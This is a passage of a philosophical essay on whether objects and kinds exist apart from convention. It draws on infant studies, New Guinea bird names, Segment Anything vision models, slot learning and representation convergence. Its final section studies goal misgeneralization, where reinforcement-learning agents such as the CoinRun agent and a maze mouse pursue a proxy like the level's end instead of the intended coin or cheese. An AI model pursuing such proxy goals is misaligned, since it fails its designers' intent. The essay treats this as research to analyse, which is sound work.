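The agreement about complex objects counts against Quine's explanation, because the Japanese two-year-olds had no grammar from which to learn the distinction between objects and substances. Similarly, the two-year-olds in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* extended words for solid objects by shape and words for non-solid substances by material. Language seems to matter for the wax, where the object itself offers the least guidance. A lump of wax could have almost any shape and still be a lump of wax, whereas a lemon squeezer's shape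 is unlikely to be an accident.

Even the difference over wax may only be a difference in how people interpret words. Peggy Li, Yarrow Dunham and Susan Carey found the same difference between languages in five experiments published in 2009, but not in a sixth, which didn't require anyone to interpret a noun. They concluded that English speakers guess that a new noun is a count noun because so many English nouns are. On that explanation, Japanese and English speakers see the same lump but make different guesses about what a new noun for it means.

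### 137 birds in New Guinea

The agreement described so far has mostly been about single things, but the biologist Ernst Mayr reported agreement about kinds. He collected birds in the mountains of western New Guinea in 1928, where the local people had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished. They confused only two drab species that look much alike. In the 1960s Jared Diamond found that the Fore, in the eastern highlands, had 110 names for 120 species.

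The names mostly matched individual species. This is stronger evidence than the totals, since 136 names that cut across the species would give the same count. Mayr took the match as evidence that species are real, and a realist about kinds can argue that two groups with no shared training were unlikely to arrive at the same divisions unless those divisions already existed.

A conventionalist can reply that the match between the two groups' classifications shows only that human beings are alike. Zoologists and New Guinean hunters have the same eyes and ears, and both need to predict what a bird will do. Creatures that found their way by smell might have grouped the birds differently.

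Bats provide a test of this reply. Until the 1990s, zoologists and everyone else in Britain used one name, the common pipistrelle, for what turned out to be two species of small bat. The two look almost the same, and their calls, strongest at about 45 kilohertz in one and about 55 in the other, are far above human hearing. Shared senses explain why people used a single name, but not why the bats fall into two groups that differ in their calls and DNA and rarely interbreed. The bats were sorting themselves into these groups before people noticed the difference. Birds also sort themselves when they choose mates, and many rely on plumage and song, which people happen to see and hear well. This could be why the hunters and the zoologists did so well with birds.

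The agreement is weaker for larger groups. The Kalam, another people of the New Guinea highlands, don't count the cassowary, which is large and flightless, as a bird, but they do group bats with birds. Zoologists group animals by descent, while the Kalam grouping reflects flight and the cassowary's special place in their lives. Both groupings follow real differences, as do Dupré's two ways of grouping oaks.

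### What a convention has to start from

The infant studies are evidence that people first divide the world into objects without relying on convention in the strict sense. The evidence is strongest for things that hold together and move separately, such as rods, cups and pumpkins. The studies leave much room for convention in how we divide up twigs and lumps of wax, when we say a car in a crusher has stopped being a car, and what we count as pointing.

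These studies don't refute the broader claim that objects depend on human ways of thinking, since infants are human too. The bats count against it for some kinds, since nobody's way of thinking had separated them. Whether or not that claim is true, two people can agree to call a thing a pumpkin only if they are already attending to roughly the same part of the scene, so their shared attention can't come from that naming convention.

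## A click on a photograph: how vision software chooses an object

Early in the forum discussion, a user called Fire Ologist offered face recognition as a real device that sets boundaries. It separates one thing from the rest of the scene, though its boundary might cut off an ear. noAxioms considered it another device that works only because somebody has conveyed a meaning to it, here through programming and a huge database. Count Timothy von Icarus mentioned number-plate readers, which can read even handwritten temporary plates because they detect an overall form. They too need instructions to process only the plate-like parts of an image.

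noAxioms had once worked on software for a robot arm that lifted parts out of a jumbled bin. The program could recognise a part from any angle and grip it in the right place, although certain water pumps defeated it. Here too the engineers had supplied the description in advance. But they couldn't have chosen just any bounds for the part. If they had described the left half of a pump, the arm would still have lifted a whole one, because the metal holds together.

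When software draws a line around part of a photograph, nothing comes away from the picture, so there is no physical resistance to correct a wrong line.

### One click, three answers

A photograph is a grid of coloured dots called pixels. To *segment* it is to mark the pixels that belong to one thing, and these pixels form a *mask*. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, can make a mask from a single click. The user adds no words, so the click only points to a place in the photograph.

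*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a click on a shirt, which could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. If the click lands on a pocket, it could also mean the pocket. The paper's model, SAM, uses three networks to handle the click. A large one turns the photograph into numbers that summarise what is at each place, and a small one turns the click's position into numbers. The third combines the two sets of numbers to produce masks, which mark the pixels that belong to an object.

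If such a system can return only one mask, it learns to average the possibilities, and the result may fit neither the shirt nor the person. SAM therefore returns three masks. The researchers found this enough for most cases, since candidates are seldom nested more deeply than whole, part and subpart. Midas's twig, branch, tree and forest are four nested candidates, so three masks could not cover them all.

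Suppose that a training picture contains a shirt of 6,000 pixels, which an annotator has outlined, and that the click lands on its pocket. The table compares SAM's three masks with the annotator's. Overlap is the number of pixels that two masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. (The real training uses a more elaborate measure of error.)

| SAM's mask | Size | Overlap with the annotator's shirt | Effect of training |
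|---|---|---|---|
| The pocket | 300 pixels, all on the shirt | 300 / 6,000 = 0.05 | none |
| Most of the shirt | 5,400 pixels, all on the shirt | 5,400 / 6,000 = 0.90 | moves closer to the shirt |
| The person | 20,000 pixels, including the shirt | 6,000 / 20,000 = 0.30 | none |

Training corrects only the mask with the smallest error, so nobody has to decide what a click on a shirt means. The pocket and person masks count as neither right nor wrong here. If the annotator of another picture outlined a pocket, training would improve the pocket mask instead.

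The user still needs one answer, so SAM estimates each mask's overlap with the correct mask and selects the one with the highest score. Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with a strong earlier program on 23 collections of pictures, and the selected mask did better on 16 of them. When they instead used whichever of SAM's three masks best fitted the labelled answer, SAM did better on all 23. So in at least some of its failures, SAM had drawn a better mask but given it a lower score.

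In tests on photographs of people, the software's selection overlapped with the labelled person by an average of about 55 per cent after one click and about 90 per cent after three. The extra clicks supply some of the information that a single click leaves out.

Sometimes none of the three masks is what the user wants. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) describes a user who wants to mark only the skin of a face, but SAM's mask of the whole face includes the hair. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) points out that an object of interest in a medical scan may consist of several disconnected parts. A doctor may have good reason to treat these parts as one object, but a click on one doesn't indicate the others.

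### Ten million outlines by hand

noAxioms said that no device can be pointed at a thing and report its boundary. SAM comes close to being one, at least for pictures, and it needs no description at the moment of use. But its training started from human outlines.

Professional annotators, helped by early versions of SAM, first produced 4.3 million masks by clicking on objects in 120,000 photographs. They made another 5.9 million by outlining things the software had missed in 180,000 photographs. In the last stage, the software worked without human clicks. It placed a grid of 32 by 32 points (1,024 automatic clicks) on each of 11 million photographs and kept about 100 masks per photograph. The version of SAM that Mintun and colleagues mainly tested learned only from these 1.1 billion automatic masks, but the software that drew them had learned from the annotators.

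The researchers gave the annotators no list of categories. They suggested that annotators outline things they could name or describe, start with the most prominent, and move on if a mask took more than 30 seconds. Although nobody recorded the names, language could still influence which outlines SAM learned from. Someone with a word for pockets may well outline pockets, and hardly anyone would outline a tree trunk together with the dog beside it.

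The automatic stage used a different filter. SAM estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to the mask, and the software kept only masks whose outline hardly moved when the cut-off for that likelihood changed slightly. This probably favours outlines that follow a sharp change in the picture, such as the edge of a sleeve against a wall, which doesn't depend on any annotator's vocabulary.

Comparing SAM with a program trained on LVIS, an older collection of labelled pictures, reveals one sort of convention that SAM did not learn. Every mask in LVIS is a simple polygon without holes, so the mask of a ring-shaped cake would include the plate visible through the middle. A program trained on LVIS can learn such conventions and score well by following them. On the official measure, SAM scored 44.7 on LVIS and the program trained on it scored 46.6, but people who rated the masks preferred SAM's.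 Mintun and colleagues suspect that the other program had exploited the collection's conventions. If so, the convention about holes affected the official scores but not the raters' view of what makes a good outline.

A mask also can't distinguish between some candidates. A rabbit and its attached parts, Quine's example, cover exactly the same pixels, so no number of clicks or annotators could train SAM to choose between them.

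### Does a mirror include its frame?

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that also takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or a box drawn around an example, and outlines everything in the picture that matches. Meta says its later update, SAM 3.1, is more accurate in crowded scenes. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the move from SAM 2 to SAM 3 as a change from a spatial problem to a semantic one, since the software now has to match words with what is in the picture.

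A phrase conveys intent in conventional words, which noAxioms's puzzle rules out. Even so, a phrase can be ambiguous. "Mouse" may mean an animal or a computer device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. A box around one dog is also ambiguous, since it could be a request for all dogs or only for dogs of that breed. The researchers' system for collecting training phrases discarded "it" and "them" as too unspecific, though these words are about as close as a phrase can get to a bare touch.

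To measure how far people agree, the researchers had three annotators work separately on each pairing of picture and phrase in one test set. The annotators sometimes disagreed about where the edges ran, how many houses or pieces of broccoli there were, and whether a vehicle was a Jeep. The main score, out of 100, combines how well two sets of outlines match with how well they agree on whether the object is there at all. Annotators paired at random scored 55.5 against each other, while the best-matching pair for each phrase scored 76.2.

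Carion and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous. The gap may overstate the ambiguity, because the best of three pairs would beat a random pair even if the annotators had only made careless slips. On the full test, which includes many phrases for things that are not in the picture, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8. SAM 3 got credit for matching whichever of the three annotators it came closest to, so comparing it with the random pairs understates how far it is from human performance.

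Without special handling, SAM 3 tended to return conflicting readings of an ambiguous phrase, because half the training data might follow one reading and half the other. The researchers therefore trained two versions of the component that decides which masks fit the phrase, and for each example they corrected only the version that came closer to the right answer. The two versions learned to pick out different things in the same picture for the phrase "large circular shape". Another component predicts which version is more likely to be right. This method reduced overlapping results by 15 per cent.

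For some uses, the disagreement is worth keeping. Experts often outline the same lung nodule differently, and *A Probabilistic Segment Anything Model for Ambiguity-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* (Ward and Imran, 2025) adapts SAM to produce a range of outlines similar to the experts'. A doctor can then see how uncertain the nodule's edge is, which a single mask would not show.

One experiment with SAM 3 helps to separate learning what a phrase applies to from learning to outline objects. The researchers trained versions with and without *hard negatives*, which are phrases that nearly fit a picture but don't, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese. With 30 of these per picture, SAM 3's score for judging whether a thing was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, while its score for outlines barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.8.

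Carion and colleagues also report that SAM 3 has trouble with unfamiliar specialist concepts, such as types of aircraft, and that outlines carry over to new kinds of pictures more easily than concepts do. Both results suggest that outlining a thing depends less on vocabulary than classifying it does. But the software had already learned from millions of human-made outlines, so the results can't show that outlining is independent of people.

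Human judgment influenced even the masks that nobody looked at. The researchers used Wikidata, a public database, to build a catalogue of 22.4 million entries that guided the search for things to label. They then trained language models on human verdicts to accept or reject masks. These models agreed with the majority of annotators 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an individual annotator. For these masks, a correct mask was therefore one that most annotators would accept.

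### Slots without labels

*Object-centric learning* tries to find objects without anyone's outlines. A network has to describe a picture with a small number of separate containers, called *slots*, and then rebuild the picture from them. The usual design works like this:

1. A network turns the picture into a grid of features, which are numbers that summarise what is at each place.
2. The slots compete for each place, so the more one slot takes of it, the less is left for the others.
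3. Each slot updates its contents to summarise the places it has won. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a few times.
4. Another network uses only the slots to rebuild the picture or its features.
5. Training adjusts the networks so that the rebuilt version comes closer to the original.

Nobody specifies for the network what counts as an object. Its designers hope that the most compact way to describe a scene is to give each object its own slot. One patch of a red cup predicts the rest of the cup well but the table poorly.

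This works well for simple computer-generated scenes, but photographs are much harder. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2023), Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues tested it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. On average, the slot that best fitted a labelled object overlapped with it by only about a third.

Researchers are still working out how many slots to use. For a photograph of two cups on a table, three slots would be enough for the cups and the background. With seven, the spare slots may split a cup into a handle and a bowl, and with two, the cups may have to share one. *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots, while *QASA* (2026) adapts their number to the picture. *TSA* (2026), a paper on video, cites other work on objects being split across too many slots.

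A slot that holds only the handle isn't obviously a mistake, since the handle is a candidate object too. To call it a mistake, researchers need a standard, and they usually score the network against labels, even though it learns without them. *Slot-RAE* (2026), for example, evaluates its slots on COCO, which has more than 80 object categories, and on Pascal VOC, which has 20. COCO has a category for people and one for ties but none for shirts, so a slot that neatly covers a shirt would match no category.

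*Slot-RAE* also includes a test that relies less on a list. It generates new pictures by swapping slots from one scene into another. If a slot holds a whole cup, a whole cup should appear in the new scene. This is a little like lifting a pump out of a bin, except that what comes along is determined by the network that draws the new picture, not by the cup's material.

Designers therefore still supply the number of slots or a method for setting it, the features, and what the network has to rebuild. They also supply photographs that somebody chose to take. Mintun and colleagues found photographers' usual biases in every collection they compared, and in some collections the photographers tended to put objects near the centre. A still photograph also leaves out movement, which four-month-old infants seem to rely on most. Video includes movement, so a slot could in principle follow whatever moves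 together.

### Whether separate networks end up alike

If networks with different designs and training all came to organise the world in the same way, that organisation might come from the world itself. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that something like this is happening, and called the idea the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network's representation of a picture or sentence is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the claim that pictures and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and that networks approach a shared representation of that reality as they grow larger and more capable.

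Researchers can test this by comparing neighbours. They take 1,000 captioned photographs and, for each one, list the ten others whose numbers are closest to it in a vision network. They then do the same for its caption in a language network and count how many items appear on both lists. Lists from two unrelated networks would overlap by about one per cent by chance, so an average of three out of ten would be striking. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes another test, called *stitching*, in which researchers join part of one network to part of another and see whether the combination still works.

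Some of the reported agreement may come from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the original evidence on technical grounds, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reads this criticism as suggesting that the apparent agreement may partly reflect a growing number of possible accidental correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adjusted the measures and still found that vision and language networks relate items in similar ways, both among near neighbours and across the whole collection. This agreement generally increased with the networks' capacity but weakened sharply under stricter tests of whether the distances between items also match.

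Few researchers seem to doubt that representations converge to some degree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

Different networks can also contain the same information without using it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied whether language models' representations contain information about whether their answers are correct. A simple classifier could extract this information across different models with 66 per cent accuracy, but removing the relevant part of the representation changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' predictions. The researchers also found that hard problems make the models spread their attention widely, which makes their representations more alike. This similarity may come from the difficulty of the problem rather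 than a shared understanding of it.

Even strong convergence would be weak evidence for independent objects if the networks had learned from the same people. People take the photographs and write the captions, and they mention dogs and trees but never a "trog". The agreement over birds in New Guinea raised a similar doubt. Training networks on recordings that nobody had framed or described would be a better test.

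The usual comparisons also concern whole pictures and whole sentences. Even if two networks both placed every photograph of an oak close to every photograph of a beech, we could not infer where a twig ends or whether a twig is an object at all. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the related objection that measures of similarity can't determine what a representation is about. Even if two frogs' brains responded identically to flies and pellets, the response could be about flies alone or about both.

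If networks trained on truly independent data found the same structure, that would count against the view that the world is dough, neutral between all ways of cutting it, since that view gives no reason to expect them to agree. But Einheuser's conventionalist could accept that result, as with Tahko's argument from electrons. To support realism about objects more directly, networks would have to draw the same outlines in the same scenes without learning from human outlines or relying on a designer's choice of slots. Even then, a realist would have to explain why those outlines mark objects and not just differences in the stuff.

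## A mouse in a maze: which target a trained agent has acquired

Vision software only outlines things, but a trained agent moves towards them, so people can watch where it goes and try to work out what its target is. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent makes moves in a game or some other setting and receives a number, the reward, after each move. Training adjusts the program so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. The designers express their intent in the rule for giving rewards, but the agent receives only pictures of the game and the rewards, never the rule.

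### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, shown on the screen as a mouse, learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but seems to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

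"The end of the level" could mean the end wall or as far right as possible. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Its target therefore seems to have been a direction rather than an object. An agent like this could collect thousands of coins without having to distinguish a coin from the wall behind it.

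Varying the object's position in training changes which target the agent acquires. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In the maze, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level and afterwards went to coins anywhere.

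Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how few training levels need to distinguish the intended goal from a substitute for an agent to learn the intended one. On their definition, a level doesn't distinguish the two if every best way of pursuing the substitute is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner doesn't distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of levels. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough for the mouse to pursue the cheese rather than the dish.

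Standard training aims at a high average reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 100, a mouse that always runs to the corner still does almost as well as possible, so training has little to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. With these methods, the mouse learned to go to the cheese even when only 1 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner. The most advanced version worked in every game they tried, with as few as one informative level in 100,000, though it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score. If no level separated the cheese from the corner, the methods failed unless they could also edit levels to create one.

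### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Everything that had earned a reward in training was both yellow and a line, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer one object to the other. The researchers therefore call this a misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines. The agent usually goes to the gem whatever anyone wanted from it, but whether that is a mistake depends on what somebody wanted, as with the drinks machine in Panama.

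*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports experiments on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simpler maze. It attributes much of the apparent preference for colour over shape to how the agents detect colour. A digital picture stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red numbers or the green ones. A red line on a black background doesn't show up in the green numbers, so an agent that relies on those can detect only the gem.

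When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made their agents choose between a red line and a green line, some chose red, about as many chose green, and many had no strong preference. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting settings and the levels it trains on. The researchers described the target as "yellow", though "whatever shows up in the image's green channel" would fit some of the agents better. However, an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for only about half of the variation in how strongly it favoured the gem.

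More recent agents, unlike the earlier ones, were generally influenced more by shape than by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, 96 of them on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that the agent had never met.

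The choices were also surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and predicted that the agent would usually reach the higher-scoring object first. Scores worked out from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest. The training had not required the agents to choose consistently across pairs. Perhaps it is better, then, to say that such an agent has acquired a ranking of features than one object as its target.

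### Two targets that fit every move

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to put a number on how well a candidate target fits. Behaviour is goal-directed towards some quantity to the extent that the hypothesis that the agent is maximising that quantity predicts the behaviour well. They calculate the score like this:

1. Choose a candidate, such as getting the cheese.
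2. Work out how an agent with that target would move at every level of skill, assuming as little else about it as possible.
3. Find the level of skill that best predicts the moves the agent really made.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would have got.

In their example, a mouse stands at a fork, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its score is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.19, and if it moves at random, its score is 0. In bits, the unit used earlier to measure what Midas's touch left out, the first two scores are 1 and about 0.28.

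Now suppose the cheese is always at the right-hand end of the maze, and the mouse turns right 100 times out of 100. As targets, "the cheese" and "the right-hand end" both predict every move, so both get the maximum score. The table shows what happens if the cheese is sometimes on the left and the mouse still always turns right.

| Runs with the cheese on the left | Score for "the cheese" | Score for "the right-hand end" |
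|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 out of 100 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10 out of 100 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50 out of 100 | 0 | 0.69 |

For the third row, the best hypothesis about cheese is that the mouse goes to it nine times out of ten. The score is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.37. The measure can therefore distinguish the two candidates, but only if the mouse reaches one without the other in some runs. Taylor made much the same complaint about the torpedo, whose path fitted several goals.

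A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69 for "the cheese", because its moves would be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues say one could add a minus sign for such cases. A more serious limitation, which they also discuss, is that the result depends on which quantities somebody thinks to measure. If nobody considers the right-hand end, the mouse in the bottom row seems to have no target. But any agent that always makes the same move in the same situation gets the maximum score if the candidate target is its own moves.

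### Looking inside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying an agent's internal workings might help with these problems, and the CoinRun agent offers an early test. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and that having a coin in the picture made no noticeable difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it.

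Someone who looked only at the critic would conclude that the target was the wall. The behaviour seems a better guide here, because the critic helps train the actor but the actor doesn't need it to choose a move. So anyone who finds something inside an agent that looks like a target also has to show that it affects what the agent does.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the task but held up when the researchers changed details unrelated to the goal. Its internal states were also consistent with treating it as goal-directed. However, things that only looked like goals could influence its moves, so its exact target is still open to doubt.

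Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can identify a network's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's stored settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because very different settings can produce the same behaviour, although they admit that the failure might be due to the program. The program also examined only stored settings, so its failure is weaker evidence about an agent's internal states during a task.

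### This cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger

Their main objection applies to both approaches. Even if everyone agrees that the mouse is after the cheese, its goal could be this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or an end to hunger. It could be to eat the cheese now, or to secure it and eat it later. One can add a condition to any description of a goal and ask whether the agent's goal includes it. Each condition doubles the number of candidate goals, as each extra particle doubled the number of candidates in Midas's lump.

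Some of these questions have straightforward tests, at least for a real mouse:

| Alternative to "this piece of cheese" | A run that could tell them apart |
|---|---|
| any piece of cheese | swap the piece for another one |
| something yellow | put a yellow block in its place |
| an end to hunger | feed the mouse beforehand |
| the joined parts of this piece of cheese | none |

Without such tests, the measure can give a misleading answer about hunger. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for getting the cheese is at least as high as the score for ending hunger. Watching more runs of the same sort could never show that the mouse was trying to end its hunger. Feeding the mouse first might show this, because a mouse that stops running to the cheese when it is full is responding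 to something besides the cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the list of possible conditions has no end, and Fodor's point about properties that always occur together applies to training as much as to evolution. But there is still a fact about how the agent would behave. Once training is over, the network's settings determine how likely it is to make each move in response to any picture, including pictures nobody will ever show it. Whether the mouse would run to a yellow block is therefore settled before anyone tests it.

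A mouse that runs to a yellow block has either mistaken it for cheese or successfully found something yellow, and it is difficult to say which. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a mouse can be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow, because a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. On that view, running to the block would be a mistake. But one could equally say that the mouse was always searching for something yellow, and that cheese was the only yellow thing in its usual surroundings. The designers of a trained agent can say whether a run to the block counts as a failure, but we learn nothing new about the agent from their answer.

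### Relative to a frame, like velocity

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the doubt from goals to *agency*, by which they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They work with a definition that sets four conditions, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice that somebody has to make first:

- The system must have a boundary. A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or without it. A program that plays a maze game uses a random number generator, which one could count as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.
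- It must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model identifies something as a source of action can depend on which variables the model includes.
- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C behaves exactly as if its goal were to set the room to 20 °C, so we need some principle to exclude goals of that sort.
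- It must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different moves in different situations is adaptive if any change in the moves counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and describe the choices as arbitrary. They present this as a philosophical argument and say they have not yet formally defined a frame or given a proof.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model that somebody has used to describe it. Abel and colleagues' argument doesn't establish this, because something can be relative to a frame and still be objective, as velocity is. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and neither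 figure is more correct. The choice of frame is arbitrary, but once someone has chosen one, her velocity in it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The same is true of the scores for the mouse. Two people who choose the same candidate target and watch the same runs will both get 0.37 for "the cheese" in the third row of the table, whether or not they like the result. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that a system behaves as if it had a goal when its entropy, roughly its disorder, decreases, so that many different starting points lead to a few final states. Samengo imagines a gas in two connected chambers and a demon that opens a small door only for molecules moving from right to left. If we count only the gas as the system, its entropy falls, and it behaves as if it wanted to gather on the left. If we include the demon and its memory, the entropy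 stays the same. Once an observer has chosen the boundary, what happens to the entropy inside it is not up to the observer. Samengo says that observers and the world share the credit for agents.

Velocity has other features that agency may lack. We can convert a velocity from one frame to another, here by adding 100 km/h, and some facts are the same in every frame. If the carriage door is 10 metres ahead of the passenger, she reaches it in 7.2 seconds, whether we say that she is moving at 5 km/h towards a stationary door or at 105 km/h towards a door that is itself moving at 100 km/h. Agency has only parts of such a system. Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the mouse's score unchanged, and the theorem about cheese and hunger relates the scores for two different targets, but no general rule converts a score from one choice of boundary and variables to another.

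Almost anything can get a perfect score for goal-directedness if someone chooses the target to suit it, so some principle has to exclude those choices. Physicists don't have to rule out similarly trivial frames in which everything moves at the maximum speed. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness in predicting or explaining behaviour as one possible principle, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible. Whether a frame predicts well is objective, although which behaviour is worth predicting depends on who is asking. So goal-directedness might not be objective, but its being relative to a frame isn't enough to show that.

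### When the purpose defines the cheese

So far, we have taken the cheese to be a definite thing and asked whether the mouse was after it. In their October 2026 preprint, *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, Jakovac and Telcs start instead from the set of all possible states of the universe. No agent can keep track of every detail of these states, and most details make no difference to its purpose, so it groups together states that differ only in irrelevant ways. They call such a group an *object class*. For example, the class for a book contains all the states in which the book exists, regardless of where Mars is.

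This reasoning may be circular. If the mouse's purpose is to get the cheese, what counts as cheese depends on which details matter to getting it. But it is hard to say which details matter without already knowing what counts as cheese.

Jakovac and Telcs say that artificial agents may have goals imposed from outside. The purpose of such an agent can be stated without mentioning objects. For example, a mouse and a piece of cheese might each be in any of a maze's nine squares, while a lamp next door is on or off. This gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible states. A designer can assign a reward of 1 to the 18 states where the mouse and the cheese share a square, and 0 to the other 144. The resulting list of 162 numbers contains no words for mice or cheese, and it shows that the lamp is irrelevant, because switching it on or off never changes the reward.

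The list avoids the circle, but it only sorts whole situations into those that earn a reward and those that don't. It doesn't pick out material objects with boundaries, because nothing in it marks where the cheese stops and the floor begins. Similarly, we can group together all the states in which the book exists without settling whether a loose dust jacket is part of it. The cheese in the maze has boundaries only because the designer decided in advance to treat it as one thing that occupies one square.

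Jakovac and Telcs say that for living things, the purpose is typically to maintain the agent in its environment. That purpose already involves an object, the agent. A realist can accept this and say that an organism's boundaries, at least, don't depend on any purpose. Someone who says the organism is also just a grouping made for a purpose has to explain whose purpose it was, which is close to Elder's objection that conventions need people.

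Another way out works for both kinds of agent. The circle is not a problem if the purpose and the grouping develop in turn, so that neither has to be complete before the other begins. Brown and Young's agents are a simple example. After training on one object and then another, they continued to favour features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. What an agent came to pursue in the first stage therefore influenced which differences between objects mattered to it in the second. The first stage started from a network with random settings, which did not yet have a purpose.
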